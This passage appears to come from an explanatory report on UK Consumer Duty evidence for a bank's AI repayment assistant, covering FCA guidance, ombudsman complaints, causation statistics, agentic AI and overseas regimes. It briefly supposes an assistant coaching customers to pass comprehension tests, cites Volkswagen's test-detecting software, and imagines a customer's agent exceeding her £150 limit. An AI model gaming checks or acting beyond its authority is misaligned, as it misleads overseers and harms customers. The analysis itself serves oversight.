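The FCA may also use AI to find such cases. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail financial* (2026) lists an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model" among the review's recommendations. If software reads firms' returns first, a bank might be tempted to tailor its returns to the software, which would be another way of gaming a measure.

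Supervisors who want an independent view can use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA either appoints an expert, known as a skilled person, or requires the firm to appoint one, and the firm pays. A skilled person could regrade 1,000 of the assistant's chats or recalculate its failure rates from raw data. How useful the review is depends on the scope the FCA sets. A review of whether the bank's controls operate as designed could be favourable even while 380 of 1,000 customers with health conditions fall behind again.

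### A good average and one customer's complaint

Suppose a man tells the assistant that he has just started cancer treatment and will soon be on half pay. The assistant bases his payments on his full salary, and his plan fails in month three. The bank has a well-run trial showing that the assistant reduces plan failures by 5 percentage points.

A trial that compares an AI assistant with staff on average does not settle an individual customer's complaint. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case, taking account of the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice. A customer would probably win if the transcript showed that the assistant ignored what he said. If the assistant handled another customer's chat carefully and she later lost her job for reasons nobody could foresee, her complaint might fail even if the assistant were worse than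 staff on average.

Process evidence is therefore more valuable here than for judging the whole service. The bank needs the full chat, the income and spending figures the assistant used, the calculation behind the payment and the model version. If it has kept only the assistant's summary, it may be unable to show what the customer was told.

In July 2025, the Treasury proposed requiring the ombudsman to find a firm's conduct fair and reasonable if the firm complied with the relevant FCA rules. More disputes would then depend on whether the firm complied. But the firm would still have to show that it complied in the individual customer's case, and good average outcomes across its customers would not prove that.

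The courts are a harder route for customers. They cannot sue for damages for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, so they would need another claim. They could rely on certain other FCA rules. Borrowers could also argue under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 that their relationship with the lender was unfair, and the lender would then have to prove that it was fair. A disabled customer could also claim discrimination. Group figures might then matter a great deal, because some discrimination claims depend on showing that a practice disadvantages people who share a characteristic.

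### Harm to a group and proof for one person

Evidence can satisfy one reader and fail another, most clearly when the question is causation. Suppose a large trial established that 380 of the 1,000 customers with health conditions had plans that failed with the assistant, and that only 250 would have had failed plans with staff. The assistant would then have caused 130 extra failures, and a supervisor could reasonably require the bank to fix the problem and consider compensation.

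A customer from this group who sues has to show that the assistant probably caused *her* plan to fail. From the group figures alone, the share of failures that the assistant caused is at least:

(failure rate with assistant − failure rate with staff) / failure rate with assistant

This is (38% − 25%) / 38%, or 34%. The result exceeds 50% only if the assistant more than doubles the failure rate, which here would require a failure rate with staff below 19%. If the assistant also prevented some failures, it caused more than 130 others, so the formula gives a minimum.

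English judges have been cautious about deciding individual cases on figures like these, notably in the Supreme Court's asbestos case *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). The customer would do better with evidence about herself, such as a message giving her rent, together with a plan that left it out. The bank could have caused 130 failures and still lose few claims, so a low number of successful claims would not show that it had done little harm.

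### What the FCA published in October

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's help. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel. Firms can use them to learn what the regulator approves of, but not to judge how common good practice is, because firms that volunteer for a regulator's testing scheme are probably more careful than most.

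EconoTimes reports that the examples address testing results across customer groups and assigning responsibility, and that the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services from third parties. All three points apply directly to the repayment assistant. On testing, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, similarly said in The Asian Banker's *UK’s FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* that a firm building a model has to think about "who you're testing it on and what the impact will be".

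A bank must still choose the groups, the smallest gap worth detecting and the length of follow-up, because the examples are not rules. Two banks could both say they test across groups, even if one follows 1,000 customers with health conditions for a year and the other compares satisfaction scores among 50.

Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, argued that governance has to distinguish between uses of AI because each carries different risks. It seems right for the evidence required to vary by use too. A tool that sets people's debt payments probably needs a 12-month holdout, but one that summarises calls for staff does not.

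### When a supplier runs the model

The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). WilmerHale says firms should understand a model's limitations, where its training data came from and how its behaviour drifts. A bank that rents a large language model may never learn where the training data came from, because developers rarely disclose that data in full.

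Outcome evidence helps when a bank can't see inside a supplier's model, because the bank can still count failed plans, grade chats and run a holdout. Explaining a result is harder. If failures rise after an update, the bank has to find the cause and fix it, but the supplier may be the only party that knows what changed.

The contract therefore affects what the bank can prove. It should require the supplier to give notice before an update and to keep the old version available long enough for the bank to compare the two on randomly chosen customers. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and should then limit what the assistant decides.

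Banks that share an AI supplier face a problem that none of them can solve alone. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Mills Review identified shared dependence on AI as a risk outside the supervision of individual firms. If ten banks used the same model and it set payments too high for people with irregular incomes, each bank would compare itself with the other nine and find nothing unusual. The Duty's standard of a prudent firm doing similar business would also be harder to apply, because the similar firms would all have the same fault.

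### Customers who send their own agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA set out its approach to agentic AI. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, the risks it creates and the controls needed in real time and under stress. It plans to keep assessing agentic services as they change, so firms will need more than evidence from the launch.

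The statement also covers customers who use their own agents. A firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to grant an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within set limits. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

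Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to accept any repayment plan up to £150 a month, and it agrees to £200 with the bank's assistant. The transcript would show a polite and complete exchange between two programs, but not that she had set a limit or knew about the plan. To establish both, the bank would need a record of the authority she gave and a message confirming the terms directly to her.

EconoTimes reports that 20% of the 5,026 consumers in an FCA-commissioned survey said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that could act within preset instructions. If the same share of the bank's customers did so, agents would negotiate 8,000 plans a year. This estimate is rough because the survey measured intentions and did not focus on people in arrears. Still, the bank should track these plans as a separate cohort. It should give its comprehension tests to the customers themselves,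 since an agent could answer every question correctly for someone who had never read the plan.

Customers may also misunderstand their rights. Only 40% of survey respondents correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse for investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. A customer whose own agent made a mistake might complain to the bank, to the agent's provider or not at all. Rusu said in October that the FCA would work with other regulators, firms and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, but gave no deadline.

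### AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing allows firms to try AI systems in real-world conditions with the FCA's support and oversight, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, offers computing power, data and tools for earlier-stage experiments. The FCA confirmed live testing in September 2025, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The first cohort, which the FCA announced that December, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

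The FCA set out the next phase of the AI Lab in a speech on 21 April 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026). A second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA speech on the next phase of fintech innovation* (2026).

Live testing can show things that simulated customers can't, such as whether people in arrears reveal their other debts. It also lets a supervisor see the evidence before the service reaches everyone. But the second cohort will have had little more than eight months by the end of December. Even a repayment plan agreed on the day of the speech would not have reached month 12 by then, so the tests could provide data on early payments and graded chats but not the bank's main outcome measure.

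The evaluation will be most useful if the FCA reports what firms compared their systems with, how many customers were involved and which systems firms changed or withdrew. A list of successful launches would mainly show that the scheme helps firms launch. Participants remain subject to the Duty, and a bank could not treat taking part in the scheme as proof that its customers did well.

### Enforcement so far

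By early December 2026 the FCA appeared to have published no Consumer Duty enforcement decision about a firm's use of AI. Lawyers expect that to change, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings of tougher supervision and enforcement over failings the regulator had detected at more than 200 firms. The lack of cases so far is weak evidence of how customers have fared, because investigations can take years and supervisors often settle problems privately.

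The first cases may not depend on outcome measures. *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), on the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog Regulation Tomorrow, suggests that a firm could breach the older principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control if it does not understand how its models make decisions or does not monitor their outputs. The FCA could use the firm's records to prove that nobody monitored an assistant, but proving that the assistant harmed customers would require evidence of what would have happened without it, which the firm may never have collected.

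Banks have an incentive not to look for harm, because a bank that runs a holdout and finds that its assistant harms a group has produced the best evidence against itself. The FCA can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to look as serious in its own right, and by giving credit to firms that find harm early and repair it.

### Existing rules or firmer guidance

The FCA's main argument for relying on existing rules is that AI changes too quickly for rules of its own. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months", as BCLP reports. He again discussed AI outpacing traditional regulation in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). The Mills Review called the present framework a "credible foundation". A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the Duty and the Senior Managers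 Regime will remain unchanged, although it expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

Firms have welcomed the absence of AI-specific regulation but found it hard to work out how existing rules apply in new situations, according to the Latham & Watkins article. They also have a lot to read, since five bodies produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, by Addleshaw Goddard's count. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) describes discussions in which participants questioned what a "human-in-the-loop" means as AI takes more decisions. In practice, an employee who spent three minutes approving each of the assistant's 40,000 plans would need 2,000 hours a year, and three minutes is too short to read most chats.

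The Treasury Committee thought the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It wanted practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on how much assurance senior managers need. Citizens Advice had called in 2022 for firms to account for algorithmic pricing decisions. The case for firmer guidance rests partly on fairness between firms, because if each chooses its own tests, the one with the least demanding tests will report the fewest problems.

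The FCA's argument about speed is strong against rules on how to build a model, but much weaker against rules on measuring what happens to customers. A missed payment means the same thing whichever model was used to agree the plan, and a year's follow-up does not go out of date when the supplier releases a new version. The FCA could therefore say more about comparators, group sizes and follow-up without writing rules for a particular technology. The risks are that firms would treat its examples as the most they need to do, and that small lenders could not meet standards designed for a bank with 40,000 cases.

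The legal scholar Lauren Willis would go further and require firms to show, through independent testing of their actual customers, that enough of them understand the product. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), she argues that firms can comply with disclosure rules and still leave customers confused, because they control the design and marketing around the disclosure. Under her proposal, a firm that profits from confusion would have a reason to simplify what it sells.

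Willis's proposal would fix some of the weaknesses in firms' own tests. For example, wording that only 75% of customers understand has about a 1% chance of reaching an 80% pass mark in a test on 400 people, compared with 26% in a test on 50. However, someone has to set the pass mark and pay for the testing. A customer can also fully understand a plan she can't afford, so the method suits the Duty's consumer understanding outcome better than the other three.

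In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, argues that the case for performance-based rules has rested largely on theory, and that they work only as well as regulators can specify and measure the performance they want. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, then polluted far more on the road.

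Coglianese's warning applies to Willis's tests as well as to the FCA's outcomes, since an assistant could learn to teach customers the answers. Prescribing steps would not necessarily be better, because the bank can complete every step and still have 8,000 failed plans. A better response is to protect the measures from gaming and have outsiders collect part of the evidence.

### Colorado, Singapore and Australia

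Colorado shows what a prescribed test might look like. A state law of 2021 bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft regulation on how life insurers should test for this:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, using a specified statistical method.
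2. Compare approval rates and premiums between groups, allowing for a few permitted factors such as age and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums, test the individual variables to find the source.

Insurers would know in advance what to do, and the regulator could compare their results. If the same trigger were used for failed plans, it would apply to the bank's gap between vulnerable and other customers, which is exactly 5 points, but not to a gap of 4.9. Under a rule that named only "vulnerable customers", the bank would not have to check subgroups such as people with health conditions, whose failure rate is 38%. For 200 bereaved customers, a true gap of 5 points would usually not be statistically significant.

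The Monetary Authority of Singapore lets firms choose how to show that they produce good outcomes. Its fair dealing guidelines, which it extended to all financial institutions in 2024, set five outcomes, including that firms offer products suitable for their target customers and handle complaints independently, effectively and promptly. Its 2018 principles on AI cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency but set no numerical test. Breaching the guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can take a breach into account when it assesses a firm, so in practice a bank has to persuade its supervisor more than a court.

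Australia combines a broad standard with some exact ones. Financial services licensees must act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and lenders generally have 21 days to respond when a customer reports hardship, so the regulator can prove a missed deadline by comparing two dates. In 2025 a court fined National Australia Bank and a subsidiary A$15.5 million for missing deadlines on 345 hardship applications.

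Proving that a lender's help did not work is much harder. In a 2024 review of home lenders, the Australian regulator found that about 40% of customers whose payments were reduced or deferred fell into arrears right after the help ended. That figure is closer to what matters to customers, but it doesn't show how many would have fallen behind with better help. An AI assistant that responds promptly could meet every deadline without reducing the share of customers who fall into arrears.

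### An outcome case for the repayment assistant

The law firm Kennedys, in *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, recommends a Consumer Duty "evidence pack" that records how a firm considered and tested customer outcomes, and how it monitors and remedies poor ones. The reader must still work out what those records prove. An outcome case explains this in a written argument that customers are well served, linking each claim to evidence and stating what would refute it.

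Suppose the bank runs the 10% holdout for a year, so that 36,000 customers agree plans with the assistant and 4,000 with staff. It also checks credit files for new borrowing, and sets a limit in advance of 1 percentage point more than with staff. Its outcome case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Known gaps | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer plans fail than with staff | 20% failed with the assistant and 25% with staff, a difference of 3.6 to 6.4 points | Leaves out people who never agreed a plan; averages several model versions | Of everyone assigned, fewer end up with a lasting plan than with staff |
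| Customers do not borrow more to keep up | 14% took new credit, compared with 14.5% with staff (−1.6 to +0.6 points) | Misses loans from family and skipped essentials | New borrowing exceeds the limit, or a survey finds more missed rent than with staff |
| Vulnerable customers do at least as well as with staff | **Not established:** 24.5% failed, compared with 22% with staff (−1.8 to +6.8 points) | Only 400 vulnerable customers had staff; others are unrecorded | A larger comparison shows a higher failure rate with the assistant |

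The third claim stays in the table because leaving it out would hide the most important gap. Of the 3,600 vulnerable customers who used the assistant, 900 had health conditions, and 342 of their plans failed (38%). Only 100 people with health conditions dealt with staff, so the bank could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 12 percentage points for this group.

The bank should act now rather than wait for a larger trial. It can offer trained staff to anyone who mentions an illness, read the 342 files and check whether the next cohort does better. In the following year, it could assign half of its other vulnerable customers to staff to get a clearer answer.

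The case also needs an expiry date, because the supplier will keep updating the model. The bank could renew the case every year and reopen it at once if early missed payments rise above 22% in any month or if an audit finds that the assistant has ignored a serious disclosure.

The directors could accept the first two claims and record that they are not satisfied with the third. A supervisor would probably start with the third. If one of the 342 customers complained, the ombudsman would need that customer's chat, the calculation behind the payment and the bank's explanation of why it was fair.
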